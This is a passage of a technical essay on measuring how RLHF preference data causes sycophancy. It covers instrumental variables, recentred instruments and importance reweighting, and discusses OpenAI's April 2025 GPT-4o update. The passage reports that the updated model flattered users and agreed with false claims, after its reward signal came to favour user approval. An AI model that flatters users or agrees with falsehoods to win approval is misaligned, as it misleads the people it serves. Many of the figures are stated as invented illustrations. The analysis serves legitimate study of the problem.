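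Suppose two groups of raters have labelled the same pairs, and a coin decides which group's labels train each run. The numbers are invented. The agreeable response wins 60 per cent of relevant comparisons in one group's labels and 50 per cent in the other's. The resulting policies agree with false claims 34 and 29 per cent of the time on average. The estimate is

$$\frac{34-29}{60-50} = 0.5$$

so each extra point of data lean raises the agreement rate by half a point. Several things have to be true for that reading:

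- The coin alone decided which labels each run used, and there were enough runs to rule out chance as the reason for the 5-point difference.
- All runs had the same starting policy, prompts, responses, number of comparisons and training settings.
- The labels reached the policy only by training the reward model.
- The groups differed only in their liking for agreement, or their other differences had no effect on how often the policy agrees with false claims.
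- If the effect varies between runs, the first group's labels never gave a run a lower lean than the second group's would have.

Even then, 0.5 is only the average one-round effect for leans between 50 and 60 per cent, with these pairs and this KL penalty.

The fourth condition is the least likely to hold, but the developer can look for violations because both groups have labelled every pair, whereas patent offices almost never have two examiners decide the same application. Suppose that, among 1,000 relevant pairs, the agreeable response wins 600 times in one set of labels and 500 in the other. The difference could come from 100 pairs switching towards agreement and none away, or from 180 switching towards it and 80 away. Many switches away from agreement would suggest that the groups also disagree about something else.

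Some of those switches will be noise. Ali and colleagues found that people rated the same response differently 85.3 per cent of the time on their five-point scales. The developer should therefore compare the disagreement between groups with the disagreement between two halves of one group.

A second instrument can correct for a difference that the developer has found. Suppose the longer response wins 8 points less often in the first group's labels, so those raters also favour brevity. In another set of runs, the developer randomly flips labels in pairs that match on agreeableness, lowering the longer response's win rate by the same 8 points. If this raises the agreement rate by 2 points, and the effects are assumed to add up, the preference for brevity accounts for 2 of the original 5 points. The other 3 points come from the lean, and the corrected estimate is 0.3.

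### When the policy decides how many comparisons matter

The two-group design gives every run the same pairs. In a running loop, each policy generates its own pairs, so the policy affects how many of them are relevant. If a policy agrees with a false claim with probability p, two independent responses to the same prompt differ in whether they agree with it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 per cent when p is 10 per cent and 42 per cent when p is 30 per cent.

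The data lean doesn't show this difference because it is a share of the relevant comparisons. A lean of 60 per cent could come from 180 comparisons or from 420, and the larger number gives the reward model more evidence. An analyst could reasonably count the relevant comparisons that agreement-leaning raters judged instead, but that count isn't random even if comparisons are assigned to raters at random, because some policies produce more relevant comparisons than others.

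Suppose there are two topics with 500 prompts each, and a separate coin toss for each topic decides whether agreement-leaning raters judge it. Policy A starts with an agreement rate of 30 per cent and policy B with 10 per cent. Each relevant comparison judged by those raters adds 0.01 points to the next policy's agreement rate, and nothing else changes. The table shows the possible results. "Surplus" is the number of comparisons minus its average over all possible coin tosses.

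| Topics judged by agreement-leaning raters | A: comparisons | A: surplus | A: next agreement rate | B: comparisons | B: surplus | B: next agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (25% chance) | 0 | −210 | 30.0% | 0 | −90 | 10.0% |
| One (50% chance) | 210 | 0 | 32.1% | 90 | 0 | 10.9% |
| Both (25% chance) | 420 | +210 | 34.2% | 180 | +90 | 11.8% |

With A and B equally common, a line fitted to the agreement rates and the numbers of comparisons has a slope of 0.046, more than four times the true effect. This is because policy A tends to have more relevant comparisons regardless of the coin tosses, and it was already more agreeable before them. If the two policies agreed 70 and 90 per cent of the time, the slope would be too low, because the more agreeable policy would have fewer relevant comparisons.

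Borusyak and Hull (2020), in *Non-Random Exposure to Exogenous Shocks*, analyse this problem in general. They imagine an island where the government builds roads in random places. This doesn't randomise how much each region benefits, because a new road is more likely to be near central regions, which therefore gain better connections on average than coastal ones. If rising seas meanwhile make the coast less attractive, a regression estimate of the roads' effect will include the resulting difference between the coast and the centre.

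Let z be the instrument and μ its average over all the ways the coins could have landed, given the pairs that the policy actually wrote. If the coins are unrelated to u, the other causes of behaviour, Borusyak and Hull show that

$$\text{average of } z\,u \;=\; \text{average of } \mu\,u$$

All of the bias therefore comes from μ. Using z − μ (the surplus in the table) as the instrument removes the bias and gives the correct effect of 0.01. Borusyak and Hull call this recentring. The analyst can also keep z as the instrument and control for μ.

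In this example, the number of topics that went to agreement-leaning raters would also be a valid instrument, but it gives a coin flip that moved 210 comparisons the same weight as one that moved 90. The recentred count gives more weight to the policies whose data changed more, which should make the estimate more precise. When Borusyak and Hull applied this idea to the expansion of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme, their standard errors were 60 to 70 per cent smaller than with a conventional instrument.

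The developer can use the policy's past behaviour to predict how strongly each coin will shift the data. *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments* (2025) makes similar predictions for markets from earlier market shares, which are endogenous. The recentred instrument stays valid because it averages to zero over the random shocks, whatever the shares were. In a loop with several rounds, the developer should calculate μ by redrawing only the current round's coins, with that round's pairs held fixed.

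Recentring depends on knowing the correct probabilities. Borusyak and Hull studied employment near new high-speed railways in China, and a large apparent effect disappeared after they adjusted for which places were likely to benefit. For this adjustment, they had to assume how likely each line was to open. Sheng and Torgovitsky (2026) found in *What's the Magic Formula Instrument?* that small changes to those assumed probabilities could produce estimates ranging from a large negative effect to a large positive one.

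A developer who tosses the coins knows the probabilities exactly, so this criticism applies only if people interfere with the assignment. If staff sometimes move a difficult topic to raters they trust, the recorded coin toss no longer matches the actual assignment. Recentring also does not fix violations of the exclusion restriction. If the agreement-leaning raters also prefer short answers, the recentred estimate of the effect of agreement still includes the effect of brevity.

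## Can accidents of production serve as instruments?

Randomisation has to be planned in advance, so it can't be applied to rounds that are already over. Past rounds do contain unplanned disturbances, such as a contractor closing down or raters tiring before a deadline. Economists often use such accidents as instruments, like the storms that raised the price of whiting. For preference data, an accident can replace randomisation only if the model's behaviour didn't cause it and nothing else that affects the model changed with it. It should also end within a round, because an instrument that persists gives the wrong one-round effect when behaviour carries over between policies.

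### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost at once that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

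OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines its signals, but a simple sum shows how a new one could tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing with a false claim 0.2 below correcting it, while user ratings score it 0.5 above. If the ratings have weight w, the total gap in favour of agreement is

$$-0.2 + 0.5\,w$$

In the ideal solution from earlier, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that agrees half the time, the policy agrees 12 per cent of the time when w is 0, 27 per cent when w is 0.2, 50 per cent when w is 0.4 and 73 per cent when w is 0.6. These numbers are invented. The ratings are identical in all four cases, so a launch that changes the weight is a poor guide to what would happen if the ratings changed.

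### What the A/B test measured

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and usage. If the company assigned users at random, as is usual, the difference between the groups is a sound estimate of the whole update's effect on those metrics. The results were favourable, but none of the metrics distinguishes a useful answer from a flattering one, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. The company launched the model even though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off.

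The test also ran in the wrong direction for estimating the one-round effect a. It randomised which finished model people used and recorded how they reacted, so it measured an effect of the policy on feedback, which is closer to the feedback coefficient b. Suppose the new version agreed with false claims 20 percentage points more often and its approval rate was 4 points higher. Dividing 4 by 20 would give the effect of agreement on approval only if the versions differed in nothing else that users cared about, but they also differed in memory and knowledge.

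In a newspaper investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different recipes. OpenAI A/B tested a handful of them, and the winner, known internally as HH, was the one that users preferred and returned to most often. User preferences thus affected the released model in two ways, through the reward signal and through the choice of candidate. Even if no candidate had trained on thumbs-up data, picking the one users liked best could have favoured a more flattering model. A record of the training data would not show this second effect, much as it would not show a bias towards agreement among the raters who labelled the validation set.

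### Why neither the launch nor the rollback isolates the ratings

Comparing GPT-4o before and after the launch gives the combined effect of all the changes, but reveals little about the effect of any one of them.

| Version | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Old model | 20% |
| Old model plus user ratings | 24% |
| Old model plus memory and fresher data | 22% |
| Old model plus all three | 35% |

The launch shows only the 15-point rise from 20 to 35 per cent. Adding the ratings to the old model raises the rate by 4 points, but adding them to a model that already has the other changes raises it by 13. The effect of the ratings therefore has a single value only once the rest of the training recipe is fixed.

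OpenAI is better placed than outsiders to find that value. The company says it often tests minor adjustments independently before combining them, so it may still have versions that differ by only one adjustment. Testing those for sycophancy would be more informative than comparing releases. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their diagnosis is plausible, and they had access to the training details, but neither Hill and Valentino-DeVries nor OpenAI describes a version retrained without the ratings.

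OpenAI rolled the model back because of its behaviour, so the rollback is not a valid instrument. It also reversed every change in the bundle at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had altered the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. A before-and-after comparison that includes Sunday night therefore combines the effects of the prompt change and the rollback. The restored version was not a neutral baseline either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that it was a March update called GG, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

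The rollback changed which model users were rating, but it may not be a valid instrument for estimating b. Many of those users had just read about the flattery, which could have changed how they rated any answer. Haavelmo's newspaper report had the same effect on buyers and sellers. OpenAI then changed the feedback system too. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and was revising how it collected and used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

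### Users who write the prompts and judge the answers

Assigning prompts at random stops hired raters from choosing what they judge, but users who give thumbs-up ratings are judging answers to their own questions. In their simulation of raters with different goals, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured how the damage grows as goals and prompts become more closely linked. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and added synthetic labels for the combinations it lacked, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour.

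The pair could therefore control how closely goals and prompts were linked. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. The share of comparisons in which the rater's goal matched the kind of prompt ranged from 50 per cent (no link) to 100 per cent (a perfect link). On each set they trained three kinds of reward model with five random seeds. The basic model received the goal as an extra input, and another had a separate output for each goal. The third, called adversarial, also had a penalty for revealing the goal in its internal representation. The table shows test accuracy for the basic and adversarial models.

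| Goal matches prompt in training | Basic, matched tests | Basic, mismatched tests | Adversarial, matched tests | Adversarial, mismatched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the link tightens, accuracy rises on matched tests and falls on mismatched ones. A developer who checks a reward model against more ratings from the same users sees only matched tests, so stronger confounding would make the model look better. The adversarial method helps only while some mismatched examples remain in training. Real users would be harder to handle, because the experiment gave the models each rater's goal, which a product log doesn't record. The experiment also stopped at the reward model, so it doesn't show how much a trained policy would change.

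The same link rules out most shifts in who uses a product as instruments. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. A warmer model may have encouraged that use, so the shift could partly be a response to the model's behaviour. The shift also lasted, and it changed the prompts as well as the ratings.

Such a shift would fail as an instrument even if it had an outside cause. Suppose a school holiday raises the share of prompts asking for advice from 20 to 40 per cent and lowers the share about homework from 80 to 60 per cent. If the agreeable response wins 70 per cent of relevant comparisons about advice and 50 per cent of those about homework, the data lean d rises from 54 to 58 per cent. As with random pairing, d changes but a reward model with enough data learns the same preferences as before. The developer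 could reweight the comparisons to keep the mix of prompts fixed, but in this example that would remove the whole rise in d and leave no instrument.

Users also vary in how much care they take. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally asks a user to choose between two responses. It assumes that each user judges carefully some of the time and otherwise picks at random. Under that assumption, a wave of casual sign-ups would add random labelling errors like those discussed earlier, so it couldn't isolate the effect of agreeableness.

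Cai and Li propose estimating attentiveness by having two different models write the responses and checking how often each user prefers the stronger one. For most of their analysis, they assume that the stronger model's average win rate is the same across all users' prompts. If the stronger model wins 60 per cent of the time overall, a careful user who asks only questions that both models answer equally well will split their choices evenly and look inattentive. Filtering out that user would change the mix of prompts again. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when the assumption fails.

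### When a contractor leaves

Changes of contractor look more promising because they replace the raters and often have commercial causes, but the reason for each change matters. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, and days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with the firm. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had already been winding the work down because it needed more specialised data for more advanced models. The same plans presumably affected how it trained those models, so the change may not have been the outside shock that its timing suggests.

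Google is a better candidate. Fortune (2025) cites a report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave Scale because of Meta's stake. Meta's purchase has no obvious connection with how agreeable Google's models were. But a new vendor brings different people, instructions and quality checks, and probably stays for years. A single permanent switch also coincides with everything else that changed around the same time.

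A company with several projects could do better by comparing those that used the departing vendor with those that didn't. In an invented example, the lean falls by 5 points and the agreement rate by 3 in the affected projects, while both fall by 1 point in the others. Subtracting the changes in the other projects leaves falls of 4 and 2 points, so the estimate is 2/4, or 0.5. This removes any change that affected all the projects equally. It doesn't remove the effect of other differences in taste between the vendors' raters, and it would mislead if the affected projects were already changing at a different rate from the others.

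Some departures don't shift the relevant data. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the annotation firm Sama is liquidating and blames lawsuits. Lawsuits are a plausible outside cause, but Meta and OpenAI had both stopped using Sama by then, so its closure can't serve as an instrument for their current preference data.

Removing individual raters can change d and also weaken the feedback from y to d. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) describes contractors who reportedly lost work on ChatGPT-related projects for using AI to complete evaluation tasks. If some of them used ChatGPT to make their judgments, the model's own tendencies were entering its preference data directly, and removing those contractors would reduce that feedback. An analyst who treated the dismissals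 as only a change of personnel would overlook this effect.

### Interrupted data collection and revised guidelines

An interruption has the advantage of being short, at least if the supplier recovers. In April 2026, Meta paused work with Mercor, a company that supplies experts for AI training, after attackers compromised open-source software that Mercor used. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) describes the pause, and Fortune (2026) reports that the hackers claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. The attack was not a response to any change in how agreeable Meta's models were, so the cause of the pause seems to be external.

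It is less clear what the pause changed. Losing a supplier for a few weeks mainly reduces the number of comparisons and may not change their lean. The accident would then be an instrument for the quantity of data, which can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the KL penalty. Even that requires the developer to carry on as usual. A team that runs short of comparisons may reuse old ones, have an AI judge fill the gap or delay the next policy, and each choice gives the interruption another way to affect the model's behaviour. The length of a training round also matters, because a three-day failure would affect many successive versions at a company that retrains as often as Cursor, but only a small part of one round in a quarterly pipeline.

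Revised guidelines usually fail as instruments because developers revise them to correct faults they have seen, as Meta's team did. The revisions also tend to stay in force, and may reach the fine-tuning staff as well as the raters.

A mistake in the rating guidelines would be more useful as an instrument than a deliberate revision. Suppose a faulty update to the rating form hides the instruction to penalise flattery for one week, and nobody notices until the round is over. The model's behaviour didn't cause the fault, the fine-tuning staff never saw the form, and the next round uses the correct version. The developer would still have to check whether raters without that instruction judged length and tone differently. Relabelling a sample of the same pairs with the correct form would show whether they did.

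### Tired raters and different days

Raters' judgements can change over a project even when the instructions don't. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches of about 500. Their agreement, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last. Runs of identical labels grew longer, which suggests the students were paying less attention.

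The university calendar may be an outside cause of the fall in agreement. Agreement fell most sharply in the fifth batch, at the end of a teaching term, when the students had deadlines. The last batch ran into the period when they were preparing for the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement was 98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, but 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. They infer that deadlines made the students spread out their work. But this explanation came after the fact, and with only three students and one semester, it's hard to separate the effect of deadlines from that of boredom. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have agreed more because they were talking to each other.

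Raters can agree less often without changing which way they lean overall. Tired raters may just make random errors, like inattentive users. If they start choosing the longer or the first response, their errors have a direction, but one that has little to do with agreeableness. In an RLHF project, deadlines and holidays may also affect the developer's own staff.

Differences between days can be easier to use. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked the uses of antithesis that annoyed them in research papers. One annotator's rate for recent papers rose from 5.6 per cent in the first batch to 10.0 per cent in the second, which was labelled on a different day, but was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the jump raised the rate for all kinds of paper and did little to distort comparisons between them. However, the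 second batch was labelled after an analysis of the first, which may also have contributed to the jump.

Random order would do the same for preference data by making the time of a judgement unrelated to the pair. A developer could then train one policy on morning labels and another on evening labels. But a developer willing to train separate policies could instead assign the raters' instructions at random, which would have a larger and better-understood effect on the lean.

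### What the rater-state framework proposes

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the most systematic list of such disturbances. Its main hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally. If a share f of comparisons come from raters in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating response by δ, then the share of comparisons that favour validating responses rises by fδ across the dataset. In the paper's example, f is 20 per cent and δ is 15 points, so that share rises from 50 to 53 per cent. This adds 0.12 to the reward gap, which would more than triple the odds of a validating response in the ideal solution with β at 0.1.

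Adding raters wouldn't average out the shift if they all worked under similar conditions. Raters in a group who behave alike also provide less information. By the framework's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. An analyst who uses a change at one vendor as an instrument should therefore count it as one event, however many people it affected.

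The framework suggests looking for sudden changes in the labels around several kinds of event. As instruments, they vary widely:

| Proposed source of change | Main difficulty as an instrument |
|---|---|
| A new model version | It is a change in the policy's behaviour, so it can help only with b |
| A revised rubric | Usually a response to faults in the model |
| A new policy at the vendor | May have an outside cause, but tends to persist |
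| More distressing prompts in a rater's recent work | The prompts may also go into training |
| Longer sessions | Probably add random errors as well as strain |

Exposure to distressing prompts could serve as an instrument if the vendor assigned the prompts to raters at random and the developer used only the raters' later judgements of ordinary prompts. The distressing prompts would have to be kept out of training or included equally in every run.

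This is still a proposal. The framework's figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how similar preference raters' errors are. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material, and the authors say they have no direct evidence that preference raters change in the same way. They have planned a pilot but not run it. It would give 200 prompts to three public versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, saved at successive stages of training, to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It wouldn't test whether the raters' state had any effect. The prediction that comes closest to testing this is that raters increasingly prefer validation as their exposure grows. Checking it requires individual raters' histories, which only the companies and their vendors have.

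### What outsiders could learn from public releases

An outsider can test how often each public version of a model agrees with false claims. They can't calculate an instrumental estimate from that, because it requires dividing by d, which they don't see. At most they could estimate the total effect of an event, such as a contractor's departure, on the model's behaviour. Even this requires knowing which release first used the affected data, which companies rarely announce. There are also few releases to compare. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with several changes to its training.

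The GPT-4o episode shows how easily outsiders can get the order of events wrong. They could see that the system prompt had changed, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to that change as a possible cause of the flattery. After OpenAI published its longer account, Willison (2025) explained that the change had been a temporary fix made in response to the flattery.

Outsiders who train their own models can also use an accident at another company. Many developers have AI models judge their comparisons. Suppose one of them had used ChatGPT as the judge throughout April 2025, through a service that switched to the new, flattering version. For a few days the judge would have changed for reasons unrelated to the developer's own policy, and then changed back. The developer would have d, y and the exact dates, but would still need to check that the flattering version preferred flattering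 answers as a judge and that its preferences about length and tone had stayed the same.

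## When do known sampling probabilities make an instrument unnecessary?

The developer of a language model can know how likely each response was, because the software computes a probability for each word-piece as it samples it. Economists studying the fish market could see what buyers bought, but not how likely each purchase had been. If the developer also has an altered policy, such as one retrained without a particular vendor's comparisons, they can calculate how likely it would have been to write each recorded response. They can then give more weight to the responses that the altered policy was more likely to write than the original. This estimates what the altered policy's own data would have looked like, without new ratings or an instrument. Rege proves that the method works under certain conditions, the most demanding of which is an exclusion restriction.

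### Reweighting the recorded futures

In Rege's positive result, each round has three parts. A prompt x arrives, the policy gives a response A, and someone judges it. The probability of a recorded round is therefore the probability of the prompt, times the policy's probability of the response, times the probability of the judgement. If altering the policy changes only the middle factor, the other two cancel when we divide the altered probability by the original one. For a sequence of later rounds, c, what remains is

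$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_{s} \frac{\tilde\pi_s(A_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_s(A_s \mid x_s)}$$

Here π_s is the original policy in round s, and π̃_s is the altered policy after learning from the same earlier rounds. The expected outcome with regenerated data is then

$$\sum_c Q(c)\,\Lambda(c)\,\tilde F(c)$$

Q(c) is still the original learner's probability of the sequence c, and F̃(c) is the outcome the altered learner reaches if it learns from c. Subtracting the original learner's average outcome gives the regenerated-data effect. If Λ(c) were 1 for every sequence, the same subtraction would give the average frozen-data effect.

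We can check this method on the two-armed bandit from earlier. In round two, the original learner chose each arm half the time, and the altered learner chose arm 1 with a probability of 52.74 per cent. Dividing the altered probabilities by the original ones gives a weight of 1.055 to futures in which the learner pulls arm 1 and 0.945 to those in which it pulls arm 0. These weights turn the original chances of each outcome into the altered ones, and the weighted average of the final p is 54.87 per cent, the correct figure for regenerated data. The analyst needs the original learner's record but not the arms' true reward rates.

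The result also requires overlap, meaning that the original policy had some chance of producing every output the altered policy could produce. The developer must be able to measure the outcome for the altered policy, which is easy if the outcome is how often the policy agrees with false claims in a fixed test. They must also know the update rule, and in RLHF this takes more than having the training code. If staff add fine-tuning examples whenever a policy seems too agreeable, the developer has to know which examples staff would have added for the altered policy.

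### An exclusion restriction on the policy

An instrument must affect behaviour only through the data. Reweighting similarly requires that the policy affect later data only through its recorded responses. This assumption fails if a different policy would attract different prompts, or if people would judge the same response differently because a different policy is in use.

Rege lets prompts and judgements depend on anything in the record, so the condition is less strict than it sounds. A user's second message usually depends on the policy's first answer, which is acceptable because the log contains that answer and Λ includes its ratio. The condition also still holds if raters grow tired of flattering openings, provided that the log contains every response that contributed to this. It fails if raters use the policy at home, or if staff test it privately and then rewrite the guidelines.

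Reweighting can also work despite some events that bias a regression, such as the newspaper stories about flattering chatbots that influenced both raters and fine-tuning staff. If the stories were about chatbots in general, they would have appeared whatever this developer's policy was like, so they don't bias the reweighted estimate as long as the altered policy trains on the same added examples. Stories about this policy's own flattery, like those about GPT-4o, violate the condition because they depend on how the policy behaved.

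Rege proves that identification fails if the policy can influence prompts or judgements in an unknown way. The proof reuses the earlier two-round system, whose log contains no information about γ, the strength of the learner's influence on what it observes next. The 0 or 1 that the learner observes in round two can stand for a type of prompt or for a judgement. The learner has only one possible response, so every ratio is 1 and the reweighted estimate of the effect is zero, although the true effect depends on γ. Knowing the exact output probabilities doesn't help because the learner affects the data through the prompts or judgements.

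### Fixed prompts and live users

The condition is plausible when the developer chooses the prompts in advance, keeps the guidelines fixed, and hires raters who don't know which model they are judging. Simulated loops with fixed prompts and a frozen judge satisfy it by construction. Gauthier and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of prompts in their theory of the loop, so their model meets it too.

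This assumption is much less plausible in a live product. People choose what to ask partly based on how the model has treated them, and those who dislike it may leave. Their standards can also change. Suppose the agreeable response wins 55 per cent of a certain kind of comparison, but would win 60 per cent among users who had grown used to a more agreeable policy. Reweighting changes how much each comparison counts but not which response won, so the estimate stays at 55 per cent. The reward model would learn a gap of 0.20 in favour of agreement, whereas data from users of the more agreeable policy would give 0.41.

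A company could bring its users' habits into the record by logging everything they read, but Λ would then have to include the ratio for every response that shaped those habits. A product with many users generates too many responses for this to be practical.

### Weighting single comparisons

Even a small project has a milder form of this problem. Rege's formula averages over many possible futures, but a developer has a record of only one. A round of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, and the weight for that round is the product of 2,000 ratios, one for each response.

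A more practical method is to treat the comparisons as a large sample and weight each one separately. For a comparison between responses A and B, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\tilde\pi(A)}{\pi(A)} \times \frac{\tilde\pi(B)}{\pi(B)}$$

The developer then retrains the reward model with these weights. With enough comparisons, the result approximates the reward model that the altered policy's own data would have produced. This requires the stricter condition that raters do not react to earlier responses, because the weight covers only the two being judged.

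The earlier example of circular preferences shows what this can achieve. One policy's mix of agreement, correction and hedging was 45, 45 and 10 per cent, and the other's was 10, 10 and 80 per cent. Suppose the developer has 1,000 comparisons from the first policy and wants to know what the second would have produced:

| Pair | More agreeable response wins | Recorded comparisons | Weight | Weighted count |
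|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and correction | 60% | 405 | 0.049 | 20 |
| Agreement and hedge | 50% | 90 | 1.78 | 160 |
| Correction and hedge | 30% | 90 | 1.78 | 160 |

The other 415 pairs each contain two responses of the same kind. A hedge counts as more agreeable than a correction. With the weighted counts, the data lean falls from 54 to 41 per cent and the reward gap between agreement and correction goes from +0.28 to −0.59. Both match the values for the second policy's own data. The developer divides the fall in the data lean by the 35-point fall in the agreement rate to get a feedback coefficient b of about 0.36, using only one policy's log and no instrument.

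### Why long responses cause trouble

That example has only three possible responses, but a language model's response is a long string of word-pieces, and its probability is the product of the word-pieces' probabilities. If the altered policy makes each word-piece just 1 per cent more likely, the ratio for a response of 500 word-pieces is 1.01 to the power of 500, or about 145. A comparison between two such responses has a weight equal to the product of their ratios, or about 21,000. If 999 other comparisons each had a weight of 1, this one would account for 95 per cent of the total weight.

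In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below it. Suppose they vary independently, with logarithms that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If a pair contains n word-pieces, the weighted comparisons are worth about as much as this share of the same number of unweighted ones:

$$e^{-ns^2}$$

For pairs of 1,000 word-pieces, the share is 90 per cent if the ratios typically differ from 1 by 1 per cent, 8 per cent if they differ by 5 per cent, and 0.005 per cent if they differ by 10 per cent. In the last case, 20,000 comparisons would be worth about one. Reweighting might therefore work for an auditor who removes a few hundred comparisons and gets a policy very close to the original. It could not work for policies as far apart as those in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where the KL divergence from the starting policy passed 200.

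Engineers face the same difficulty when they train a policy on responses that a slightly older version wrote. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that weights for whole responses are usually too variable to use. They instead start at 1 and add each word-piece ratio's deviation from 1, rather than multiplying the ratios. For a response of 500 word-pieces, both methods give a weight of about 1.05 if every ratio is 1.0001. If every ratio is 1.01, adding gives 6 and multiplying gives about 145, so the approximation works only when the two policies are nearly identical.

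Other remedies also accept some bias in return for less noise. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes capping large weights or discarding the responses that have them. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups word-pieces into blocks to make the weights more stable. Many training systems give each word-piece its own ratio. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that this approach is unbiased, but for a different quantity from the one that whole-response weights estimate. Each ratio corrects the choice of its own word-piece but not the probability of the text before it.

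These compromises make more sense in training than in measurement. An engineer can check whether a correction improves the policy, but someone estimating the effect of a vendor's data has no such test, and a capped weight could bias the estimate by an unknown amount. Even in training, the benefit is uncertain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that such corrections sometimes only postpone a collapse, and *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) cites work that attributes stability to limits on update size rather than to the correction.

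### Probabilities that are inexact or zero

The recorded probabilities aren't exact either. Developers usually sample responses with one program and train with another, and the two give the same word-piece slightly different probabilities even with the same model. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that these differences are mostly tiny but occasionally very large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word-piece through only a few of their many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. In one such model, the upper limit on the random error in each training update was more than 20 times higher with exact correction for the mismatch than with none. The developer therefore has to save each probability during sampling, because recomputing it later with the training program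 gives a different number.

Overlap can also fail outright, because many systems don't sample from the model's full distribution. A language model's final step gives every possible response a probability above zero, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but truncation sets some of those probabilities to zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the common truncation methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely word-pieces at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

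Asghari and colleagues, for example, collected their comparisons with k set to 5, so a response that needed the sixth-ranked word-piece could not enter the data. If the altered policy ranks that word-piece fifth, it can write responses that no rater has seen, and reweighting can't supply the missing judgements. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of notes on a Chinese open model, describes a partial remedy, which is to apply the same cut-offs in training as in sampling. This keeps the training ratios consistent, but it doesn't reveal how raters would have judged the excluded responses. A developer who plans to reweight should collect at least some data without cut-offs.

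### Importance weighting for reward models

Ackermann and colleagues have applied pair weights like those above to RLHF for a different purpose, to keep the reward model reliable as training moves the policy away from its starting point. They reweight the existing comparisons towards the current policy, retrain the reward model and continue training. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to its current version instead of the original. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy doesn't keep the reward model reliable if it is too simple to match the raters everywhere.

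In the main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter policy learned to summarise Reddit posts. The team generated 278,496 pairs of responses and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The same model judged how often the finished policy's summaries beat the reference summaries. With ordinary training, they won 62.9 per cent of the time on average over three random seeds. One reweighting raised this to 71.4 per cent and a second to 73.6 per cent. Five other combinations of model and task, each run once, improved by 3 to 28 points after two reweightings. The method needed no new labels and lengthened a full run only from 549 minutes to 653.

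In a further test, the weights accounted for only part of the improvement. Ordinary training won 59.6 per cent of the time. Changing the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 68.6 per cent with one reweighting and 71.7 per cent with two. Each version was run only once, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

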